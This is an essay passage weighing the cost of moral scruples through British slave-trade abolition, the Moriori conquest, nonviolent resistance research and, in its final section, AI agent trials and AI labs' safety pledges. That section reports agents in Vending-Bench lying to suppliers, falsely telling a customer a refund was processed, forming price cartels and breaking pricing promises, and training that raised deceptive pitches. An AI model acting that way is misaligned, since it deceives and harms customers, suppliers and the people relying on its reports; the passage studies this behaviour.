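Compensating slave owners was a one-off cost. In 1833 Parliament granted them £20 million, between 5 and 6 per cent of a year's national product, given that the national debt was £800 million, or about 225 per cent of that product. Most of the planters lived in England, so much of the money probably stayed in the country, passing from taxpayers to slave owners.

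In the sugar industry, the competitive cost of abolishing the British slave trade in 1807 compounded. Plantations in Cuba and Brazil, unlike British ones, could still buy newly enslaved workers. Over the next 35 years, output in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter, while output in the competing slave economies more than tripled. Britain's share of world sugar production fell from 55 per cent in 1805 to 15 per cent in 1850, which means British production grew about 4.3 percentage points a year more slowly than production elsewhere. If that gap had persisted, the British share would have fallen below 1 per cent by about 1920.

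West Indian sugar was worth only about 4 per cent of Britain's national income in 1805. If the whole industry had disappeared, Britain would have lost that 4 per cent, plus some of the business that depended on it. A cost that compounds within one industry can therefore be one-off for the whole country, as long as the industry's people and capital move to other work.

As with a firm's lost profit, the effect of the 1.78 per cent loss on growth depends on what the country would have done with the money. Suppose a country that invests a tenth of its income and grows by 2 per cent a year loses 1.78 per cent of its income every year for sixty years.

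| Where the loss falls | Yearly growth | Size after 60 years, compared with no loss |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely on consumption | 2% | The same |
| On consumption and investment in proportion | 1.96% | 2% smaller |
| Entirely on investment | 1.64% | 19% smaller |

About a quarter of the losses that Kaufmann and Pape list fell directly on taxpayers and consumers, who paid for the navy, the compensation and the higher price of sugar. The rest fell first on merchants, shippers and manufacturers, who would have reinvested some of the money. The true effect was probably closer to the middle row than to the last. It may have been smaller still, because weavers who stopped making cloth for slave traders could make it for other buyers.

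### Was slavery still profitable?

The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that British abolition was hardly a sacrifice, because slavery in the sugar islands was already in decline and ending it served British capitalism. If he was right, Britain gave up something it no longer needed, and we can learn little from the case about how much scruples disadvantage a state.

Seymour Drescher disputed this in *Econocide* (1977), whose title suggests that Britain killed off a healthy part of its own economy. The trade figures mostly support him. World sugar production reached a new high in 1805, and Britain's share of it was still rising. The British West Indies' share of British overseas trade peaked at 21 per cent between 1803 and 1807. Kaufmann and Pape regard Williams's claim of a decline as discredited. Slavery was less profitable for British planters by 1833, but the ban had probably caused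 much of that decline, since they had gone 25 years without new slaves.

Williams also claimed that profits from slavery had helped to pay for Britain's industrial revolution, and this idea has held up better. In *Slavery and the British Industrial Revolution*, Heblich, Redding and Voth used compensation records to identify slave owners. To separate the effect of slavery wealth from other causes of local growth, they relied on weather that raised the death rate on slave ships and so, by chance, reduced some investors' slavery wealth. They estimate that this wealth raised Britain's total income by about a decade's growth, and local income by more than 40 per cent in the places most involved.

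Other economic historians think Britain gained much less from slavery than Heblich and his colleagues believe. According to a VoxEU column by Heblich and his colleagues, these historians argue that the slave trade was no more profitable than other business and that its total profits were small compared with the British economy.

A decade of growth from slavery is a one-off gain. If Britain's economy was growing by 1.5 per cent a year, it would have been about 14 per cent smaller in 1833 without slavery, and would have stayed about 14 per cent smaller if it then grew at the same rate. Abolition didn't take this gain away, because by then the profits had already gone into cotton mills and other property. Britain's record therefore shows how a country fared when it gave up slavery after profiting from it for generations. A country that had refused from the beginning would have entered the nineteenth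 century with less wealth.

### Why Britain kept its lead

Britain could absorb the losses from abolition probably mainly because it was already powerful. Its navy had defeated the combined French and Spanish fleet at Trafalgar in 1805, and no rival could exploit its losses by invading. Its main new industries didn't depend on owning sugar plantations. Cuba and Brazil, which gained most from its withdrawal, were too weak to threaten it. If France had taken over the whole sugar trade and spent the profits on warships, the same losses might have been much more dangerous.

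British consumers also bore part of the cost, paying an extra £5 million to £5.5 million a year from 1835 to 1846 because of tariffs that protected sugar grown by free workers. Over those eleven years, the extra cost was almost three times the compensation paid to slave owners. In 1841 a government that proposed ending this protection fell from power, partly because abolitionists objected to importing more sugar grown by slaves. Parliament equalised the sugar duties in 1846. British sugar purchases then increased demand for slaves in Cuba and Brazil, and so helped fund the slave trade that the British navy was trying to stop.

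The campaign survived largely because of domestic politics. Protestants outside the Church of England, the core of the abolitionist movement, made up about a fifth of voters after 1832 and often held the balance between the two main parties. Many feared that God would punish the whole nation for slavery, so they thought tolerating it was more dangerous than losing trade. A government with a safer majority might have given up when the costs rose, as Norway's parliament did when its fund's ethical rules threatened the fund's technology shares.

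Britain's efforts to force its slave-trade ban on other countries did less to preserve its lead. Other countries quickly took over the trade Britain had left, and slavers could avoid British patrols by flying another country's flag. Between 1811 and 1850, ships carried an average of about 525,000 enslaved people across the Atlantic each decade. According to *The British War on Slavery* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, the patrols took up more than 14 per cent of the navy's fleet at their peak. They captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, but were at best modestly successful at reducing the trade.

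Britain had more success when it pressured weaker governments. In 1850 its warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships, and within months Brazil began to enforce a ban on importing slaves. But when France and the United States objected to British searches of their ships, Britain backed down. By the time Brazil gave in, the British share of world sugar production had fallen to 15 per cent, so coercion came too late to save Britain's position in that market. Many people with scruples would also refuse to use such methods. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* concludes from the campaign that liberal states should use force sparingly and look for alternatives.

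### The conquest of the Moriori

The Moriori of the Chatham Islands gave up killing, a much greater sacrifice than one profitable trade. An ancestor named Nunuku-whenua banned it after a bloody conflict between groups on the islands, and his descendants kept the ban. According to Te Ara, New Zealand's official encyclopedia, they lived in peace for 600 years and numbered about 2,000 at their peak. For most of that time the ban probably made them better off, since everybody within reach obeyed it, as in a hawk and dove game with only doves.

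In late 1835, about 900 people from two Māori tribes sailed to the Chatham Islands on a British ship. They had heard that the land was attractive and believed the Moriori would offer little resistance, according to Te Tari Whakatau, the New Zealand government office that settles historical claims. The Moriori's reputation for peace thus helped to attract an invasion, unlike a trader's reputation for honesty, which can bring in more customers.

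About 470 invaders landed on 17 November, and about 430 more on 5 December. The Moriori, who numbered about 1,800, fed and welcomed them. When the newcomers began to claim the land, some Moriori wanted to fight, but a council decided to obey Nunuku's law. The invaders then killed about 300 people, a sixth of the population, and enslaved the rest. Te Ara's *Chatham Islands* reports that the Moriori didn't kill any Māori.

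It is hard to say how much of this loss was due to the scruple. The Moriori outnumbered the first group by almost four to one and the whole force by two to one. But the invaders had guns and came from a region that had been through years of war, while no living Moriori had fought in one. Suppose fighting would have given the Moriori a one in three chance of keeping their islands. The ban on killing then took away that chance, but even without the ban they would have had a two in three chance of losing, because they lacked weapons and experience. Their chance might have been much better if they could have surprised the first group before the second arrived.

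Most of the fall in the Moriori population came after the killings. By 1862 only 101 Moriori were left, and the killings account for less than a fifth of the decline since 1835. Te Ara attributes the rest to disease and demoralisation. After the first killings, the population shrank by nearly 10 per cent a year for 27 years. Disease would have killed many Moriori even without an invasion, and it also killed Māori settlers, but slavery left the Moriori very little chance to recover. One decisive defeat therefore led to a long series of further losses.

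Britain annexed the islands to New Zealand in 1842, but the government did nothing about the enslavement of the Moriori before the late 1850s. In 1870 a court awarded more than 97 per cent of the land to Māori, largely because they had conquered it before 1840 and then lived on it. The Moriori claimed the land through their ancestors and their law of peace, under which conquest gave nobody a right to land. A rule that recognises past conquests can turn a single act of violence into a permanent advantage, even if it forbids new conquests.

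A people can survive even after losing almost all its power, as the Moriori did. By 1901 only 31 Moriori lived on the main island. New Zealand newspapers wrongly announced the people's extinction in 1933, when a man named Tommy Solomon died, according to New Zealand Geographic's *Moriori, a pride reborn*. More than 1,700 people are now registered as Moriori, and in 2020 they signed a settlement with the government that included an apology, land and NZ$18 million.

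The long peace before 1835 doesn't show that the ban was safe. A people facing a 0.1 per cent risk of conquest each year still has a 55 per cent chance of going 600 years without being conquered. Anyone who looked at that history just before the invasion would have concluded that the ban carried no disadvantage.

### Movements that refuse to use violence

The Moriori neither fought nor, at first, refused to cooperate. Modern nonviolent movements do refuse, through strikes, boycotts and mass protest, which can put heavy pressure on a government. In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Stephan and Chenoweth (2008) compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to bring down a government, end a foreign occupation or break away from a state. They counted a campaign as successful if it reached its stated goal within two years of ending and had clearly contributed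 to that outcome. On that measure, 53 per cent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of violent ones.

Stephan and Chenoweth explain the difference mainly by wider participation and repression that backfires. Many people will join a strike who would never join an armed group. If soldiers shoot at unarmed protesters, the government may lose support at home and abroad, and its officials may change sides. When governments used violence against campaigns, the nonviolent ones were more than six times as likely to succeed fully as the violent ones.

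The study's own tests gave less support to one part of the explanation, that soldiers are reluctant to shoot unarmed people. Campaigns were more than four times as likely to succeed if large parts of the security forces stopped obeying orders, but nonviolent methods had no statistically significant effect on whether this happened. Soldiers' reluctance may still matter in some cases, but it doesn't seem to account for the general pattern.

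If these figures are right, giving up violence can increase a movement's power. But they compare methods, and most people in nonviolent campaigns had no principled objection to violence and chose strikes and protests because these seemed likely to work. A movement that rejects violence on principle must avoid it even where an armed revolt would have done better, so its average success rate may be lower than 53 per cent. On the other hand, a known commitment to nonviolence may attract supporters who would distrust a movement that might turn to violence.

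### Problems with the comparison

Movements also choose their methods partly according to how popular they are, which could produce the same pattern even if the method made no difference. Suppose that, whichever method they use, 100 popular movements succeed 60 per cent of the time and 100 unpopular ones 20 per cent of the time. Because popular movements can draw large crowds, 85 of them choose nonviolence and 15 take up arms. Among the unpopular movements, 15 choose nonviolence and 85 take up arms.

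| | Nonviolent | Violent |
|---|---|---|
| Popular movements that succeed | 51 of 85 | 9 of 15 |
| Unpopular movements that succeed | 3 of 15 | 17 of 85 |
| All movements that succeed | 54% | 26% |

These totals are almost the same as the real ones, although no movement in the example would gain by changing its method. Researchers can try to adjust for popularity and other differences, but they have no good record of how popular most movements were before they began.

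Another problem is that Stephan and Chenoweth's data may, as they say, be biased towards success, because observers tend to report large, mature campaigns, while a movement that the police crush in its first week may go unrecorded. They asked experts to suggest cases they had missed, and call this bias the study's major limitation. The nonviolent success rate would fall from 53 to 26 per cent only if they had missed slightly more than one failed nonviolent campaign for every nonviolent campaign they recorded. That is a lot, but it isn't absurd for a century in which many dictatorships controlled the news.

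The data on violence also have gaps, because many of the violent campaigns came from a database of civil wars limited to conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths. It leaves out small revolts that failed immediately, which makes violence look more successful, and armed takeovers that succeeded with little bloodshed, which makes it look less successful.

Campaigns are also hard to classify. The researchers counted a campaign as violent if it committed a significant amount of violence, so a movement that took up arms after peaceful methods failed might count as a violent failure. *Learning from criticisms of civil resistance*, a reply to one of the field's critics, agrees that researchers need to pay more attention to violence within mostly nonviolent campaigns.

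The most serious recent criticism of Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book comes from Crabtree and Holbein (2026), who reanalysed its data and concluded that some results had been misreported in ways that favoured nonviolence. They also found that modest changes to the statistical models altered the results, and that the book's attempts to separate cause from correlation relied on implausible assumptions. These findings weaken the claim that nonviolence *causes* success much more than they weaken the count of successes and failures.

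Even if the method makes no difference, as in the example above, a scruple against violence does not put a movement at a disadvantage. To show a disadvantage, critics would need evidence that nonviolent movements would have done better with weapons. Given the low success rate of armed campaigns, most probably would not have, though movements too small to organise a strike might have.

### Lower success rates since 2010

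Nonviolent campaigns have become more common but less successful. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) extends the count to 2019 and finds 325 nonviolent campaigns and 303 violent ones.

| Period | Nonviolent campaigns that succeeded | Violent campaigns that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 1900–2006 | 53% | 26% |
| 1900–2019 | 51% | 26% |
| 2010–2019 | under 34% | 8% |

(The figures to 2019 leave out campaigns that were still going on, and count a success only if it came within a year of a campaign's peak.)

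Governments may have learned how to deal with unarmed protest. Some now infiltrate movements and provoke them into violence, which gives the police an excuse for a crackdown. Such learning would be an example of frequency dependence, since rulers have more reason to study a method once many of their opponents use it. The provocation also suggests that these rulers would rather face violent protesters than peaceful ones.

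Chenoweth thinks changes in the movements matter more. In the 1990s the average nonviolent campaign involved 2.7 per cent of the population at its peak, but since 2010 it has involved only 1.3 per cent. Recent movements have relied more on street protests organised through social media, and less on strikes and long preparation. More than half of them had a violent fringe, compared with about a third in earlier decades. In *Updating nonviolent campaigns*, Chenoweth and Shay also found that campaigns have succeeded less often since 2001 and that incidental violence has increased.

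Success rates have fallen for both nonviolent and armed campaigns, so the fall doesn't mean that refusing violence has become a greater disadvantage. The success rate of nonviolent campaigns was about 25 percentage points higher than that of armed ones over the whole period since 1900, and at most 26 points higher since 2010.

Failure is usually less final for an unarmed movement than it was for the Moriori. Chenoweth and Shay found that nonviolent campaigns lose far fewer lives for their size than armed ones, so more of their supporters survive to try again. If each attempt had an independent 34 per cent chance of success, a movement that tried three times would have a 71 per cent chance of winning at least once. But the attempts aren't independent, because a government that has defeated one movement may arrest its leaders and prepare for the next.

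Unarmed resistance also needs an opponent that depends on the resisters or cares what outsiders think. A government needs its citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, but the invaders of the Chatham Islands in 1835 wanted the land, and no outside power was watching. The Moriori's later letters and petitions eventually reached a government that could help, but few Moriori were left by 1863, when a new magistrate began to improve some of their conditions.

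### How far three cases can take us

These cases can't show how often scruples are ruinous, because they stand out for their different outcomes. Kaufmann and Pape chose Britain's campaign because it was the most expensive international moral effort they could find, and they know of no other case that clearly meets their definition. The sources are also biased towards survivors. The Moriori's descendants have preserved their history, but peaceful peoples whose conquerors left no survivors or records are missing from any comparison.

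A single case can disprove a general claim. Britain's history shows that a state can lose income to a scruple for sixty years and remain a leading power, and the Moriori's shows that harming nobody doesn't guarantee safety. But the two differed in wealth, weapons, numbers and what they refused to do, so we can't tell from comparing them which difference mattered most. Britain might have done much worse if it had renounced war as well as the slave trade.

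Sixty years is also too short to reveal a small growth gap. If Britain's losses reduced consumption and investment in proportion, they cut its annual growth rate by about 0.04 percentage points. At that rate, the ratio of Britain's resources to those of a rival that started out equal would take more than 1,900 years to halve, and a few good harvests or a lost war could easily hide the difference. If the whole loss had come out of investment, the ratio would have taken about 195 years to halve, more than three times the length of the campaign.

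## What do trials with AI agents, and the conduct of AI firms, add?

Trials with AI agents can isolate the effect of a scruple better than comparisons between societies or firms. Britain and the Moriori differed in far more than their scruples, and an honest garage may also employ better mechanics than its rivals. A researcher can give the same AI model the same starting money, suppliers and customers, run it with and without an instruction never to lie, and repeat each version a hundred times to average out luck. The difference in average earnings is the cost of the scruple in that market, provided that the agent obeys the instruction and the instruction changes nothing else. The researcher can also vary how many competitors are honest to see whether exploitation stays profitable as it spreads.

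The 2023 MACHIAVELLI benchmark was an early attempt to compare how much reward AI agents earn with how ethically they behave. Two later sets of trials put agents into competitive markets, but the agents they compared differed in skill as well as honesty.

### Training models to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to compete for customers, voters and readers. In the sales task, a model read the description of a real electronics product and wrote competing pitches for it. Another AI model played 20 customers with different personalities, who commented on the pitches and chose between them. El and Zou then trained the first model on the pitches most customers preferred. In a second version, whose results are in the table, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments. The election task used candidates'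 biographies instead of product descriptions, and the social media task used news articles.

| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
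| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

El and Zou also looked for populist rhetoric and for posts that encouraged harmful behaviour. Misconduct rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of misconduct, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. For example, one trained seller advertised a watch case as "soft and flexible silicone" when the product description didn't mention silicone.

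However, deception probably explains only a small part of the gain in sales. Llama's trained version wrote about three more deceptive pitches per thousand than the untrained one, and won about 59 more contests per thousand than it would have by chance. Even if each extra deceptive pitch turned a certain loss into a certain win, about 56 of those wins must have come from something else, such as clearer writing. On social media, by the same reasoning, deception could explain up to two-fifths of Qwen's gain. Llama's posts there became more popular while containing less disinformation. These limits would be too low if the AI model that checked the messages missed subtle exaggerations, such as a vague claim about "high-quality materials".

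A researcher could measure how much honesty hurts performance by training another copy of each model in the same way, but without the deceptive messages. That copy might do almost as well in sales as the one trained on all the messages.

El and Zou also showed pairs of product descriptions to people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons. So the training works on human readers too, at least before they buy anything. A customer who finds out the case isn't silicone may return it and shop elsewhere next time, but the experiment ends too early to measure that loss.

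### A simulated year in the vending business

*Vending-Bench* (2025) tests whether AI agents can stay coherent over a long task by having them run a simulated vending machine. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, each agent starts with $500 and has a year to make as much money as it can. It haggles with suppliers by email, sets prices and handles refund requests. It is told that only its final bank balance counts. In a competitive version, the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can trade and exchange messages.

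In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 set a record of $8,018, up from the previous leader's $5,478. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that the model deceived suppliers about its past orders and falsely told a customer that it had processed a refund. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that in the Arena the model also formed a price cartel, sent competitors to expensive suppliers, and sold chocolate bars to desperate rivals at a large markup.

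The gains from some of this misconduct can be roughly estimated. The model wrote in its notes that not paying refunds had saved "hundreds of dollars", according to Claude World, a fan site that quotes Andon Labs' findings. A saving of $500 would be about a fifth of its $2,540 lead. The model may have saved more by lying to suppliers, since one false claim about large, exclusive orders brought a 40 per cent price cut. But an honest buyer might have got part of that discount by asking.

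In a later example, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 a can for soda and had failed to get its supplier down to $1.00. It told a competing supplier that it already paid $1.00, and the new supplier matched the invented price. On 2,000 cans, the lie is worth $700 if honest haggling would have achieved nothing, but only $300 if it would have brought the price down to $1.15.

### High earners with different habits

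Rankings of different models are weak evidence of the cost of honesty, because the models also differ in ability. In May 2026 Andon Labs found no deception by Opus 4.8, though it still fixed prices, and it earned much less than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that the newer model sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, often left its machine nearly empty, and priced drinks well above its competitors'. It also did much better when set to reason less, which Andon Labs suspects helped it remember more.

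Most of those failures have nothing to do with scruples, but honesty may partly explain why Opus 4.8 paid suppliers more than Opus 4.7 did. Opus 4.7 invented competing quotes and got suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports both honest and dishonest high earners in its results for September 2026. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed it had made the number up.

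| Model | Average final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

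Astra earned the most in this market without lying, but it might have earned more by lying. For example, if the same model would have made $17,000 by lying, honesty reduced its final balance by almost 9 per cent. The gaps between models are also small compared with the variation in results. Astra's lead over Sol is about $1,090, while Andon Labs gives a margin of $1,074 either side of Astra's average alone.

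Opus 5.5 no longer agreed to join cartels, but that can't explain why it earned about $1,950 less on average than Opus 5. Those averages come from games each model played alone, with no rivals to collude with.

One episode in the Arena shows how quickly the gain from a broken promise can disappear. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its competitors not to sell drinks below $2.15, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14, according to Inc. Russia. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day it charged $2.14 too. Sol had gained roughly a day's extra sales from that trick, a one-off gain. It could repeat the trick only if the others kept believing its promises. (Customers, of course, were better off without the cartel.)

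### One machine or many

Even a perfect comparison of honest and dishonest agents in Vending-Bench would not settle whether the cost of scruples compounds. The agents can spend their earnings on stock, but each runs only one machine, so after a while extra profit mostly accumulates in the bank.

Suppose two shops each start with $10,000 of capital. The honest shop earns 20 per cent on it a year and the dishonest one 22 per cent. If neither can expand, the honest shop adds $2,000 a year to its savings and the dishonest one $2,200. If they can reinvest everything in new machines that are as profitable as the old ones, the honest shop's capital grows by 20 per cent a year and the dishonest one's by 22 per cent, so the difference compounds.

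| | Honest shop's share after 10 years | Honest shop's share after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| One machine each, profits saved | 48.4% | 47.8% |
| All profits reinvested in new machines | 45.9% | 30.4% |

With one machine each, the honest shop's share never falls below 47.6 per cent. A trial that reports only the balance after one year doesn't provide enough information to distinguish these cases. El and Zou's win rates have the same limitation.

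Vending-Bench also omits most of what might make lying unprofitable. Andon Labs lists the season, the weather and the price among the factors that affect sales, but not how the shop treated earlier customers. In the July 2026 Arena games, agents could complain to a simulated management, which accepted the complaints and never intervened, as Inc. Russia also reports. The trials therefore come closest to measuring $G$, the gain from forbidden means in the growth gap, with mistrust and punishment largely absent. The fixed end date gives agents another reason to cheat, as approaching retirement does for a merchant's agent. Many of the models also identified the setting as a simulation, so their behaviour might differ in a real shop.

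*AutoVend* (2026) tests how agents perform over time and at different scales of operation, which could help show whether a small early disadvantage grows. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* has AI agents start real businesses with real customers, who can complain or stay away. The early businesses it lists had made only a few sales and were losing money, so there are no growth rates to compare.

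*Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters, von Recum and colleagues, 2026) studied what agents do when the firms they run lose money. Later tests in the study covered 16 newer models, two of which were "abliterated", or altered to remove their tendency to refuse requests. A test of scruples needs two models with nearly the same abilities but different refusals, and an altered model and its original could form such a pair. The study mainly examined how financial pressure leads agents towards harmful choices, rather than how much refusing those choices costs.

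### When AI developers restrain themselves

The companies that build these models also face competitors who may do what they refuse to do. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that in 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 it dropped that promise and made any pause depend partly on competitors' progress. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An executive also said that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

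Part of what a firm loses by pausing is the alignment tax, since better safety techniques would make the pause unnecessary. But refusing to profit by endangering other people is also a scruple. Anthropic treated its pledge as a means of making the world safer, not as a constraint in Portmore's strict sense. Its argument is also a forecast of the harm a lone pause would do, and the company had an interest in making that harm sound large.

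The arithmetic supports part of the argument. Suppose three companies start at the same size and each triple every year, but some stop growing for three months.

| Companies that pause | Share of each company that pauses | Share of each company that continues |
|---|---|---|
| One | 27.5% | 36.2% |
| Two | 30.2% | 39.7% |
| All three | 33.3% | – |

A single pause is a one-off cost in this example. But if one company pauses for three months every year and the other two never do, its share falls to about 11 per cent after five years. If one rival matches its pauses, each of the two has about 17 per cent, and both continue to lose share to the third. Matching removes the growth gap only if every serious competitor pauses too, or if something prevents the others from using the extra time.

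Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American companies and officials feared a unilateral slowdown would lose America the lead to China. A policy expert told Fortune (2026) that in July many signatories of a letter calling for ways to "pace" development wanted the option to slow down later, with support from a third party. As in Carlsmith's arms races, agreement depends on every company preferring a general slowdown to a race.

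In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. OpenAI pledged to match this. Anthropic went first without waiting for an agreement, which avoids the problem of constrained agents each waiting for the other to cooperate. The commitment would also burden the company much less than a pause, because evaluators need access and staff time but slow a company's growth only if their findings delay something. If the evaluators could share what they found, they could also make a later joint slowdown easier, because each company would have better evidence of whether the other was keeping its word.

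A company can withdraw a voluntary pledge when it becomes expensive, as Anthropic did with its pause commitment. Compulsory audits would bind its competitors as well. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat audit proposals in several states. A company can have good objections to a particular bill, but if it defeats a rule that would also have bound its rivals, it loses some protection for its own restraint.
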